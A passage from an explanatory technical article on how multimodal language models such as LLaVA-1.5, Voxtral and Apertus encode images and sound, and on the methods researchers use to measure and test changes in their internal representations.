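# How images, sound and other non-text inputs affect the internal representations of multimodal language models

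## How images and sound become input to a language model

A multimodal language model accepts at least one kind of input, or modality, besides text, such as images, speech, other sound, video or time series. Such a model can answer a typed question about a photograph or reply to a spoken request, though many reply only in text. The language model itself processes only sequences of vectors (lists of numbers), so another component must first convert an image or recording into vectors.

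Does an image or a sound change how a language model represents information and responds to it? If so, is the change stronger than the one the same information would cause as text, and does it last longer?

### From a photograph to an answer

A language model processes a sequence of units called tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way to build that vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. For example, the string "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" when d replaces ab, and then "ede" when e replaces dc. During training, the model learns a lookup table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. It uses the sequence of vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends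 it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

Multimodal models usually place other kinds of data in the same vector space as text. A simple example is LLaVA-1.5, an open model for images and text, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from an image encoder, a projector and an existing language model, Vicuna. LLaVA-1.5 is old and small by the standards of 2026, but An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, still describe its general design, in which an encoder feeds features into a language model, as the dominant one for image understanding.

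Suppose the photograph shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle in city traffic, and the user asks what is unusual about it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this picture to demonstrate the first LLaVA.

First, a network called an encoder turns the image or sound into features, which are vectors that each describe a part of the signal. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Software scales the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels. This gives a grid of 24 × 24 squares with one vector for each, 576 in all (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The encoder's layers mix information between squares, so the vector for the square containing the iron also reflects what surrounds the iron.

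These vectors do not yet fit the language model. The projector maps each of them into the language model's vector space. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a network of two layers:

$$H_v = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 Z_v)$$

Here $Z_v$ stands for the 576 encoder vectors, $W_1$ and $W_2$ for two learned matrices, GELU for a simple nonlinear function, and $H_v$ for the 576 output vectors. Each output vector is one image token and has the same length as a word vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes these tokens as "visual words". The name is useful but imprecise, because an image token can lie anywhere in the space and need not match any word, while a text token's vector has to come from the lookup table.

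Software then puts the 576 image tokens before the question, which is perhaps ten tokens long. *Don't Ask the LLM* reports larger counts for other models, with up to 2,880 tokens per image in LLaVA-NeXT, a successor that encodes several parts of the image separately, and 256 for each of eight video frames in Video-LLaVA.

The combined sequence passes through the layers of the language model. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers and its encoder has 24. Each layer of the language model produces one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The 576 tokens of the ironing photograph therefore have 576 × 32 = 18,432 hidden states. Researchers studying how an image affects a model's internal representations examine these vectors and those of the text tokens that follow.

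Tokens influence one another through attention. In each layer the model computes three further vectors from every token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label and the value like the content under that label. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the exact procedure. The model compares the query of one token with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For the token at position $t$, with keys of length $d_k$:

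$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

A layer runs several attention operations in parallel, adds the result to the token's hidden state, and then applies a small network to each token separately. If the query of the word "unusual" matches the keys of the image tokens around the iron, the values of those tokens make up much of the average, and information from the picture enters the word's hidden state.

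The sum runs only over positions up to $t$, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If the image comes before the question, the hidden states of the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks, and the question can only affect what later tokens draw from them. If the question comes first, the image tokens can draw on it. The training data for the first LLaVA used both orders, chosen at random.

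Because no later token can affect an earlier one, a token's keys and values stay valid once computed, and software stores them for reuse. *Revisiting Multimodal KV Cache Compression* (2025) describes two stages of this process in multimodal models. The model first processes the whole input, image and text, and stores the keys and values of every layer. It then generates the answer one token at a time, computing only the new token's query, key and value. When the model reaches the twentieth word of the answer about the ironing man, the encoder has long finished, and the model uses the stored key and value for each image token in each of 32 layers, together with the text so far. The store grows with the sequence, and Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, note that it can become the main memory bottleneck in long contexts. This is one reason developers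 try to discard image tokens. The method in *Don't Ask the LLM* keeps 192, 128 or only 64 of the 576.

Finally, the model turns the last layer's hidden state for the last token into probabilities over the vocabulary and uses them to select the first word of the answer.

### From a spoken sentence to an answer

Sound takes a similar route, but is first converted to a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Voxtral, a pair of open speech-and-text models from the French company Mistral AI, uses the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition system from OpenAI. Whisper's software resamples the recorded waveform to 16,000 measurements a second before computing the spectrogram. *Au-M-ol* (2026), on a medical model with a Whisper encoder, gives typical settings of 80 bands and 25-millisecond windows, with a new window every 10 milliseconds. Whisper's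 encoder processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026) describes this as 3,000 time steps, which the encoder's first layers halve to 1,500.

The encoder thus produces 50 vectors for each second of sound. Voxtral's projector, which its developers call an adapter, merges every four vectors into one, leaving 12.5 per second. *Voxtral* (2025) compares several rates. At 12.5 per second, transcription benchmarks showed little loss, and accuracy on a set of spoken questions was 1.5% higher than at 50. At 6.25, the error rate on French rose by more than one percentage point. The developers suspect that at 12.5 per second an audio token holds about as much information as a text token, but they did not test this directly. The audio tokens then enter the sequence alongside any text, and the layers, attention and output work as they do for the photograph.

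Voxtral pads every recording to the next multiple of 30 seconds, so a six-second spoken sentence becomes 375 audio tokens, of which only about 75 cover the speech. The sentence's transcript might take 20 text tokens. Even when two modalities carry the same information, the model receives sequences of different lengths, so a difference in its hidden states or answers may come partly from the number of tokens.

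### Other ways to connect the parts

Some models keep images out of the text sequence altogether and inject image features at several layers of the language model. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained two designs of this kind and one LLaVA-style design on the same data, with language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the first injected design, extra attention blocks sit between the layers and add image information to the hidden states $h$ of the text tokens:

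$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CA}(h, Z)$$

CA stands for cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image features $Z$. $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the block initially adds nothing and the text model works as before. The other design supplies image features as additional keys and values in the model's existing attention, without extra blocks.

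In both injected designs, every layer receives a fresh projection of the encoder's output, and the image features never attend to one another inside the language model. Image tokens therefore don't build up from layer to layer as they do in LLaVA, and the geometry of the hidden states differs. The LLaVA-style design scored best overall, with the widest margins on video and on reading text in images. Suharitdamrong and colleagues attribute this to the image tokens' ability to exchange information, which is plausible for letters that span several squares. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* combines the two approaches by adding features from every fourth layer of the encoder to LLaVA-1.5.

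Another option is to turn images and sound into discrete tokens, which are entries in a fixed list like those for text. The Swiss models Apertus 1.5, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, work this way. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate tokenizer that replaces each block of 16 × 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so an image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. A second tokenizer turns each second of sound into 40 tokens from a list of 4,096. The codes have their own rows in the lookup table, and no encoder runs inside the language model. Xu and colleagues write that, to the model, an image is "a text document in a language it has not seen before". CLIP learned from captions, but this image tokenizer learned only to reconstruct pixels, so the language model has to learn what the codes depict. Apertus 1.5 accepts text, images and sound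 but outputs only text.

Multimodal models also differ in how they are trained, independently of the form of the input. An adapted model starts from a language model already trained on text and adds an encoder for the new modality, or a tokenizer in the case of Apertus. A native model learns several modalities together from the start. LLaVA is the standard example of an adapted model. For the first version, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

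Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) use this strict definition in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. They trained 457 models, some with a separate image encoder and others that passed image squares through a single linear layer. Both kinds performed about equally well for the same amount of computation. Under this definition, a native model can have an encoder, and a model that uses discrete tokens can be an adapted one. An and colleagues instead define "native" by how deeply a model integrates its inputs, and count Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 as native although both use image encoders.

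| Model | How the input enters | Number of tokens | Training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Continuous image tokens in the text sequence | 576 per image | Adapted |
| Voxtral | Continuous audio tokens in the text sequence | 12.5 per second of padded audio | Adapted |
| Injected designs of Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Image features at several layers | None in the text sequence | Adapted |
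| Apertus 1.5 | Discrete image and audio tokens in the text sequence | 1,024 per 512 × 512 image, 40 per second | Adapted |
| Encoder-free models of Shukor and colleagues | Image squares through one linear layer | 256 per 224 × 224 image | Native |

### Where a change can be held

In this field, "change" can refer to a model's weights or its activations. Weights are the numbers learned during training, including those in the lookup table, the projector's matrices and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input. When a user submits the ironing photograph, the activations differ from those that a text question alone would produce, but the weights stay the same. Training on photographs changes the weights, and therefore the activations for every later input, including plain text.

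A change of either kind lasts only if it is stored, and it can be stored in three places. One is the current context, the sequence the model is working on, along with its stored keys and values. The photograph is present there as 576 image tokens. It also affects the text tokens after it, because their hidden states include averages over the image tokens' values. If software deleted the image's stored keys and values but kept those for the text, part of the image's effect would remain.

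The text a model has already generated is another place where an image's effect can persist. The first LLaVA answered that a man in an image was ironing on the back of "a minivan or van". If software later drops the image and rebuilds the context from the written conversation alone, those words still affect the next answer, even if they were wrong. The third place is the model's weights, where a change lasts until further training alters it.

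What remains after a user clears the context follows from the formula that Liu and colleagues give for an answer $X_a$ of $L$ tokens to an image $X_v$, slightly simplified here:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{text}})=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta\big(x_i \mid X_v,\; X_{\text{text},<i},\; X_{a,<i}\big)$$

The probability of each token $x_i$ depends on the weights $\theta$, the image, the user's text up to that point and the answer so far. Clearing the context removes all of these except $\theta$, which processing the photograph did not change. The model's probabilities in the next conversation are therefore the same as if it had never received the photograph. In Liu and colleagues' demonstration, the user clears the history and asks again what is happening in the scene. The model can describe the scene only because the new input also includes the photograph, and this time it calls the vehicle a yellow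 SUV.

The argument assumes fixed weights and no external memory. Some services keep keys and values after a conversation ends, a practice called prefix caching that *VLCache* (2025) describes. This saves computation when another request begins with the same sequence, such as a standard set of instructions, but the model would have computed the same keys and values from that sequence anyway. A chat product that saves notes about a user and inserts them into later conversations is an exception, because it carries text from one context to the next. Training on logged conversations is another, because it can carry the photograph's influence into the weights.

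## How to measure a change in internal representation

Putting a photograph before a question changes the hidden states of the question's tokens. Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from such changes. The first is that the hidden states contain information from the photograph. The second is that the model uses this information, so altering it alters later computation. The third is that the information changes the model's answer.

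Presence is the easiest of these to establish and does not imply the other two. The hidden states for the ironing photograph may contain the colour of the sky even if no answer depends on it. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in geometry problems, where the models recognised how an added line related to a figure but did not use the relation to solve the problem.

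### Comparing two hidden states

The simplest instruments compare two vectors, for instance the hidden state at the end of a question after a photograph and after a caption. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the vectors, and Euclidean distance measures how far apart their end points lie:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},\qquad \mathrm{dist}(a,b)=\|a-b\|$$

A cosine of 1 means both vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows how cosine and Euclidean distance can disagree. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.80 and a distance of 0.63. The vectors (10, 0) and (19, 6) have a cosine of 0.95 and a distance of 10.8. If the first pair were text and image states at an early layer and the second pair were the same states at a late layer, the two modalities would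 appear to converge with depth when measured by cosine and to separate when measured by distance.

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so vectors often grow longer with depth, and the distances between them grow too. Dividing the distance by the average length of the two vectors removes the growth they share. In the example, the resulting value still rises from 0.63 to 0.72 because one of the later vectors is twice as long as the other. For this reason, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which compares spoken and written questions, reports vector lengths and standardised distances alongside its main measure.

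Cosine similarity can also be high because of a component that all hidden states share. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine of 0.995, although the difference between them has not changed. Subtracting the average hidden state over all inputs fixes this and preserves the modality gap, the separation between hidden states of different modalities. If a separate average is subtracted for each modality, much of that gap is lost, and the researcher may have wanted to measure it.

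A measured change in representation is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same model and layer. For example, if the representations of two paraphrases of a caption have a cosine similarity of 0.80, the same similarity between a photograph and its caption is not evidence of an effect specific to images.

### Comparing many inputs at once

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of hidden states through the relations among the inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. Suppose a researcher has $n$ captions and the $n$ matching photographs. The matrix $X$ holds one hidden state per caption, $Y$ one per photograph, and each column has its mean subtracted. CKA asks whether captions that lie close together in $X$ correspond to photographs that lie close together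 in $Y$. With a simple dot product as the measure of closeness, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if all the vectors in one set rotate together or grow by the same factor. Take three captions with states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), and photographs with states (0, 10), (0, 20) and (0, 40). Every matching pair has a cosine of 0, yet CKA is exactly 1, because the photographs have the same arrangement as the captions. Subtracting the means has a further consequence. If every photograph's state equalled its caption's state plus one fixed vector, CKA would again be 1, however large that vector was. A high CKA is therefore compatible with a wide modality gap.

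A similarity measure can ignore too many differences between representations to be useful. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Many experiments on language models meet this condition, because they use only a few hundred inputs and the vectors often have thousands of dimensions.

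CKA also requires each row in one matrix to correspond to a row in the other. A spoken sentence usually takes more tokens than its transcript, so a researcher has to decide which speech tokens correspond to which text tokens. Hsu and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which finds the best match between two sequences while preserving their order, and then average the speech vectors matched to the same text token.

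The most serious problem with CKA is that unrelated data can score highly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) compared two independent sets of 200 random vectors, each vector with 8,192 dimensions, and obtained a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so in both sets each sample resembles only itself, and CKA counts this shared pattern as similarity. The expected score for such data is roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of dimensions, which here gives 8192/8392, or 0.976. Debiased CKA, which corrects for this by leaving out the comparison of each sample with itself, gave 0.001.

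A high CKA score is not always meaningful, even after debiasing. Tang and colleagues also compared seven language models with no common origin, and every pair had a debiased CKA between 0.61 and 0.80. The trained models averaged 0.69, while the same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46. A CKA of 0.7 between speech and text may therefore be no higher than the score of two unrelated models on the same sentences.

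Similarity scores also depend on the sample size and the version of the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 ImageNet pictures to become stable, and one needed 30,000. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that versions with different estimators, scoring scales or formulas for closeness give different results on the same data. Scores from two papers are comparable only if they use the same sample size and version.

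Nearest-neighbour overlap discards distances and keeps only the question of which inputs are close to which. For each input, the researcher lists the $k$ nearest other inputs in each set and counts the shared entries:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^X(i)$ is the list of input $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in $X$. If a caption's ten nearest captions and its photograph's ten nearest photographs have four items in common, that input contributes 0.4. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive a chance overlap of $k/(n-1)$ for unrelated representations in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. However, all the photographs could move far from all the captions without changing the overlap. The overlap can also be high merely because the inputs cover a few very distinct topics and both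 representations separate them.

Gröger and colleagues also describe an error that affects both measures. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. With LLaVA-1.5's 32 language-model layers and 24 encoder layers there are 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance results will look better than a typical one. Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing of inputs, so that captions face the wrong photographs, repeat the whole search many times, and find the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceed. The calibrated score is

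$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

so a raw 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a vision model with a separate language model. Earlier work had found that the representations in such pairs become more alike as the language model becomes more capable. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the wider geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) urges caution about that contrast because stretching all distances while preserving their order leaves neighbour overlap unchanged but can push CKA close to zero. The calibration procedure may also contribute to the difference.

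These measures describe how hidden states are arranged, not how later layers use them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that researchers have altered hidden states to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while barely changing the network's function. Hsu and colleagues found in two speech models that speech can closely match text in CKA and still lead to a worse answer.

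### Reading information out

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a hidden state $h$. A simple one for "the picture contains an iron" computes

$$p(\text{iron}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

with $w$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* names the need for labelled data and for a separate classifier in each case as the method's main drawback.

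A probe may also detect a different property from the intended one. If most pictures of irons in its training set show a laundry room, it may detect laundry rooms instead. The photograph of ironing in traffic would be a good test. A large probe can also learn the task from its own training data, so researchers train the same probe on shuffled labels to see how well it does when the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

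A researcher can train a probe to detect a property in a model's internal states for text, then test it on the states for images. If the probe works on images, both modalities encode the property along a similar direction. It can fail even when the direction is the same, because a constant offset between the modalities can push every image state to one side of the probe's threshold.

Another method needs no new classifier. At the last layer, the model turns a hidden state into scores for all vocabulary entries with an output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same matrix to the hidden state $h_\ell$ of an earlier layer:

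$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. For the ironing photograph, the probability of "iron" might be negligible at layer 10 and high at layer 25. But training adapted the output matrix to the last layer, so the matrix may miss the same information if an earlier layer holds it in a different form. A low probability is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A high probability can also mislead, because the method ranks the vocabulary even for an image token that corresponds to no word.

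When the set of possible answers is fixed, a more informative measure is the margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor. The margin depends on which answers are in the set and on whether their probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.005 and "no" 0.003, the margin between them is 0.002 before rescaling and 0.25 after, though the model would almost certainly write something else. Hsu and colleagues report margins with and without rescaling.

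### Changing hidden states

To find out whether a model uses information, researchers alter hidden states and observe the consequences. One way is to compute a mean-difference vector. Deng and colleagues took 100 pairs of images, one with a concept such as a cat and one without. They recorded the hidden state of the last token at layer $\ell$ for both and averaged the differences:

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i^{+})-h_\ell(x_i^{-})\big)$$

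Steering adds this vector to the hidden state for a new input, $h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell$. If the model then mentions a cat that isn't in the input, the vector can cause the mention. Researchers construct vectors for emotional states in the same way. The vector also includes any other average differences between the two groups of images, so closely matched pairs, such as edited versions of one picture, give cleaner vectors than unrelated photographs.

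Deng and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and set $\alpha$ to 1, so the added vector had the same size as the natural difference. For physical objects, steering at the best layer produced the concept in 59% of cases on average. They also measured how strongly the vector raised the concept's score inside the model. This internal boost was about $5\times10^{21}$ in Gemma3-4B and about $6\times10^{7}$ in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the success rates were 60% and 61%, so the much larger internal effect did not make steering more successful. When they subtracted a vector, the word disappeared from the output while internal activation for the concept rose, which they interpret as compensation.

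Even successful steering shows only that a vector can change the output, not that the model normally relies on it. Ablation addresses that by removing something. To remove a direction $v$ of length 1 from a hidden state $y$, the researcher subtracts the part of $y$ that lies along it:

$$y\leftarrow y-(y\cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the direction $v$ = (1, 0) from the vector (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0, 0.6). If answers about cats then get worse and other answers do not, the model was probably using that direction. Removing almost anything important will harm a model, so comparisons with other tasks and with random directions are essential.

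Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. The researcher runs the model once with the ironing photograph and once with a neutral image, then copies the hidden states of one layer from the first run into the second. If the model now mentions ironing, those states carried enough information to cause the answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original answer depended on them. A separate run for each of thousands of locations is slow, so attribution patching estimates the effect of a swap from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the hidden state:

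$$\Delta L\approx(a_{\text{neutral}}-a_{\text{photo}})\cdot\nabla_a L$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as an answer's score. The estimate requires only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all locations. However, it treats the model as locally linear, so it can fail when the two activations are far apart.

Some indices of text dominance, the tendency to rely on text more than on other inputs, use attention weights. But a high weight does not prove that the attended token matters to the answer. Hsu and colleagues therefore changed the weights directly while keeping the input and token count fixed. The scores of two possible answers moved further apart, regardless of which was correct. This is evidence that the model uses the attended tokens, but it does not show whether using them makes the answer better or worse.

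### Features before and after multimodal training

Unlike the methods so far, a sparse autoencoder does not require a researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a separate network, trained on hidden states, that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and expresses each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a feature to work out what it represents. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) uses such dictionaries to look for changes that multimodal training made to a language model.

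Batra and colleagues start with a dictionary of features for the original text model and continue training it on hidden states from the multimodal version, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. They use only the hidden states of text tokens, which receive information from the image through attention but stay closer to the original model's vector space than those of image tokens. Because the second dictionary starts from the first, feature 387 in one should correspond to feature 387 in the other. The cosine between their directions shows how far the feature has rotated. Batra and colleagues keep the features that are active on image questions and are in the quarter with the lowest cosine. These made up about 5% of features in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B.

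Those percentages do not measure how much training changed each model, since some features will always be in the lowest quarter. A feature may also turn because the dictionary received new data. The more convincing evidence comes from ablation. To find features for spatial relations such as "left of", Batra and colleagues selected those that were more active on spatial questions and stayed active when a neutral prompt replaced the question. Then they removed each feature's direction from the text tokens at every layer. PaliGemma 2 gave these changes in accuracy:

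| Features removed | Spatial questions | General image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random features from the same layers | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1% | −25.9% |
| Also active on images and changed by multimodal training | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| Also active with neutral prompts | −12.3% | −0.1% |

The removals in the second row had the strongest effect on spatial questions, but the last column shows that they also damaged the model's handling of images in general. The full procedure found directions with a more specific effect, although the −12.3% overstates how well it worked because it averages only the ten features with the largest drops, each scored on the examples that activated it most.

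Batra and colleagues then removed the same ten features from an earlier PaliGemma 2 checkpoint, which already accepted images but had not been instruction-tuned. The average drop was about 3%. They conclude that the later training introduced or strengthened much of the spatial processing. That is plausible, but they had picked the features for their effect in the later model, which makes a larger drop there more likely.

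### Testing whether an image is stronger than text

To show that an image has a stronger effect than text, a researcher needs to present the same information in both forms. A photograph and its caption rarely contain the same information. For example, "A man irons clothes on the back of a vehicle" leaves out the traffic, the weather and the man's posture. A caption is still a useful control, because if it produces the same effect as the photograph, the effect does not require an image. If the effects differ, the difference may come from the details missing from the caption.

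An image of written text gives a much closer match. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) present a passage either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same words. Any difference in the answer must then come from the passage's form, not its meaning. For speech, the equivalent is a recording and its exact transcript, although a voice adds tone, accent and pace. However, researchers can learn little about the effect of faces or landscapes from images of text.

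A blank or noise image controls for the presence of a picture, but it is an imperfect baseline because a blank image is itself unusual, and the model may comment that it is empty. In their attribution patching, Batra and colleagues replaced the image tokens with the average over many images, which removes the specific content but keeps the tokens in a typical range. Comparing with several neutral inputs is safer than relying on one.

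The baselines should enter the calculation for both modalities. If $y$ is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of a certain answer, then the extra effect of the image is

$$\big[y(\text{image})-y(\text{neutral image})\big]-\big[y(\text{text})-y(\text{neutral text})\big]$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.70 with the image and 0.60 with the text, but 0.40 with a neutral image and 0.20 with a neutral text. The probability is higher with the image, but the content of the text raises it more, by 0.40 compared with 0.30 for the content of the image.

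Token counts should be equal as well, or at least vary in a controlled way. LLaVA-1.5 represents every picture with 576 tokens, while a caption may need 15. Repeating words in the text equalises the length, but Hsu and colleagues found that repeating each word of a written question lowered accuracy. Merging image or audio tokens changes their content as well as their number. It is more informative to test several lengths in both modalities and check whether the difference persists.

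Finally, the researcher must check that the model can read the input. A model that cannot decipher a rendered passage will appear to prefer text. Asking the model to transcribe the passage or recording distinguishes this failure from a real preference. The main comparison can then use only the items it transcribed correctly. Hsu and colleagues checked a sample of their recordings with the speech recogniser Whisper, which transcribed 3 to 5% of words incorrectly. This check shows that the recordings are intelligible, but not that the model under study interpreted them correctly.

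### Measuring how long a change lasts

Durability is best described by a curve instead of a single number. The researcher runs two conversations that are identical except that one contains the input of interest and the other a neutral input of the same modality and length. After $t$ further tokens or turns, the effect is

$$E(t)=y_t(\text{input})-y_t(\text{neutral input})$$

where $y_t$ may be a probe's result, an answer's probability or the rate of a behaviour. Plotting $E$ against $t$ shows whether the effect fades, levels off or grows. A second curve for the same information as text provides the comparison.

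The text between the input and the measurement can affect the result. If the model writes this text freely, it may mention the photograph, and its own words can prolong the effect. If the researcher supplies the same neutral text in both conversations, any remaining effect has to come from the stored keys and values. Both versions are worth running, because the first includes the effect of the model's own words and the second excludes it.

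Researchers should also run the experiment both with the input in the context and with it removed. They can remove an image by deleting its stored keys and values or, more thoroughly, by rebuilding the context from the written conversation alone. If a photograph's effect is 0.30 with the image in place, 0.12 after the deletion and 0.05 after rebuilding, most of the effect depends on continued access to the image tokens, some persists in the hidden states of later tokens, and a small part persists through the text. As a final check, clearing the entire context should reduce the effect to zero, apart from random variation.

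Curves for different modalities can be compared in absolute or relative terms, and the results may conflict. For example, if an image effect falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and a text effect falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the text effect keeps more of its original strength (80% versus 50%), but the image effect is larger at both points.

To measure the effect of changes in the weights, researchers can give the model the same text-only questions before and after multimodal training and compare its answers, hidden states or features. If training updated only the projector, as in the first stage of LLaVA, the model's results on pure text cannot change. If training updated the language model, a difference may come from the images or from further training on new questions and answers. To separate these two causes, researchers can train a copy of the original model for the same number of steps on a text version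 of the data. Repeating the tests after later rounds of training shows how long the change lasts.

### What outputs reveal about closed models

Almost all of these methods require open weights. Computing CKA, training a probe or removing a direction requires access to the hidden states, and patching also requires changing them during a run. Companies that offer a model only as an online service usually return text and at most the probabilities of a few words.

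Controlled comparisons of outputs are still possible. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models, including the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. They first asked each model a question five times without any passage and kept it only if all five answers agreed, which indicates a stable belief. Then they supplied a passage that contradicted this belief, as text or as an image, and recorded how often the model adopted the passage's answer in all three of three attempts. From the two rates $r_I$ and $r_T$ they computed a normalised gap:

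$$G=\frac{r_I-r_T}{r_I+r_T}\times 100$$

A positive value means the model followed the passage more often when it was shown as an image. For GPT-4o the gap was +9.75 on one dataset and −14.74 on another, so the direction depended on the material. The normalisation makes models with different overall rates comparable, but it exaggerates differences between small rates. Rates of 2% and 1% give a gap of 33, while rates of 60% and 40% give a gap of only 20.

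A behavioural test can show that the form of an input changes a model's behaviour, and by how much, but not why. A closed model may follow a passage less often when it is shown as an image because the encoder misread a word, because the language model gave the image tokens less weight, or because the service shrank the image before the model received it.

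## What happens to image information from layer to layer

An image token enters the language model as a vector that doesn't match any word, and each layer then changes it. The layers may gradually make it similar to a text representation, in which case a photograph should affect the model much as a long description would. Or the token may keep a format of its own, which the model has to decode when text tokens attend to it.

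### Separate cones, shared weights

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, studied a language model that had learned only from text. They froze Vicuna-7B and trained only a small mapping network between it and an encoder for images, video or sound. They also tested versions of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen language model.

One study averaged the hidden states of each example's image tokens and those of its caption tokens, then compared the averages by cosine similarity. The averages for two images or two captions were much more similar than those for an image and a caption. Each modality, including video and sound, occupied its own narrow cone, meaning that its vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction. Image tokens also had longer vectors than text tokens in the early layers, and they changed less from layer to layer, while text tokens changed drastically in the first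 layers.

Such a cone may only reflect a large component that all hidden states of a modality share. It shows little about how the hidden states within the cone differ from each other, such as whether those for pictures of a cat and a dog differ in the same way as those for the words "cat" and "dog".

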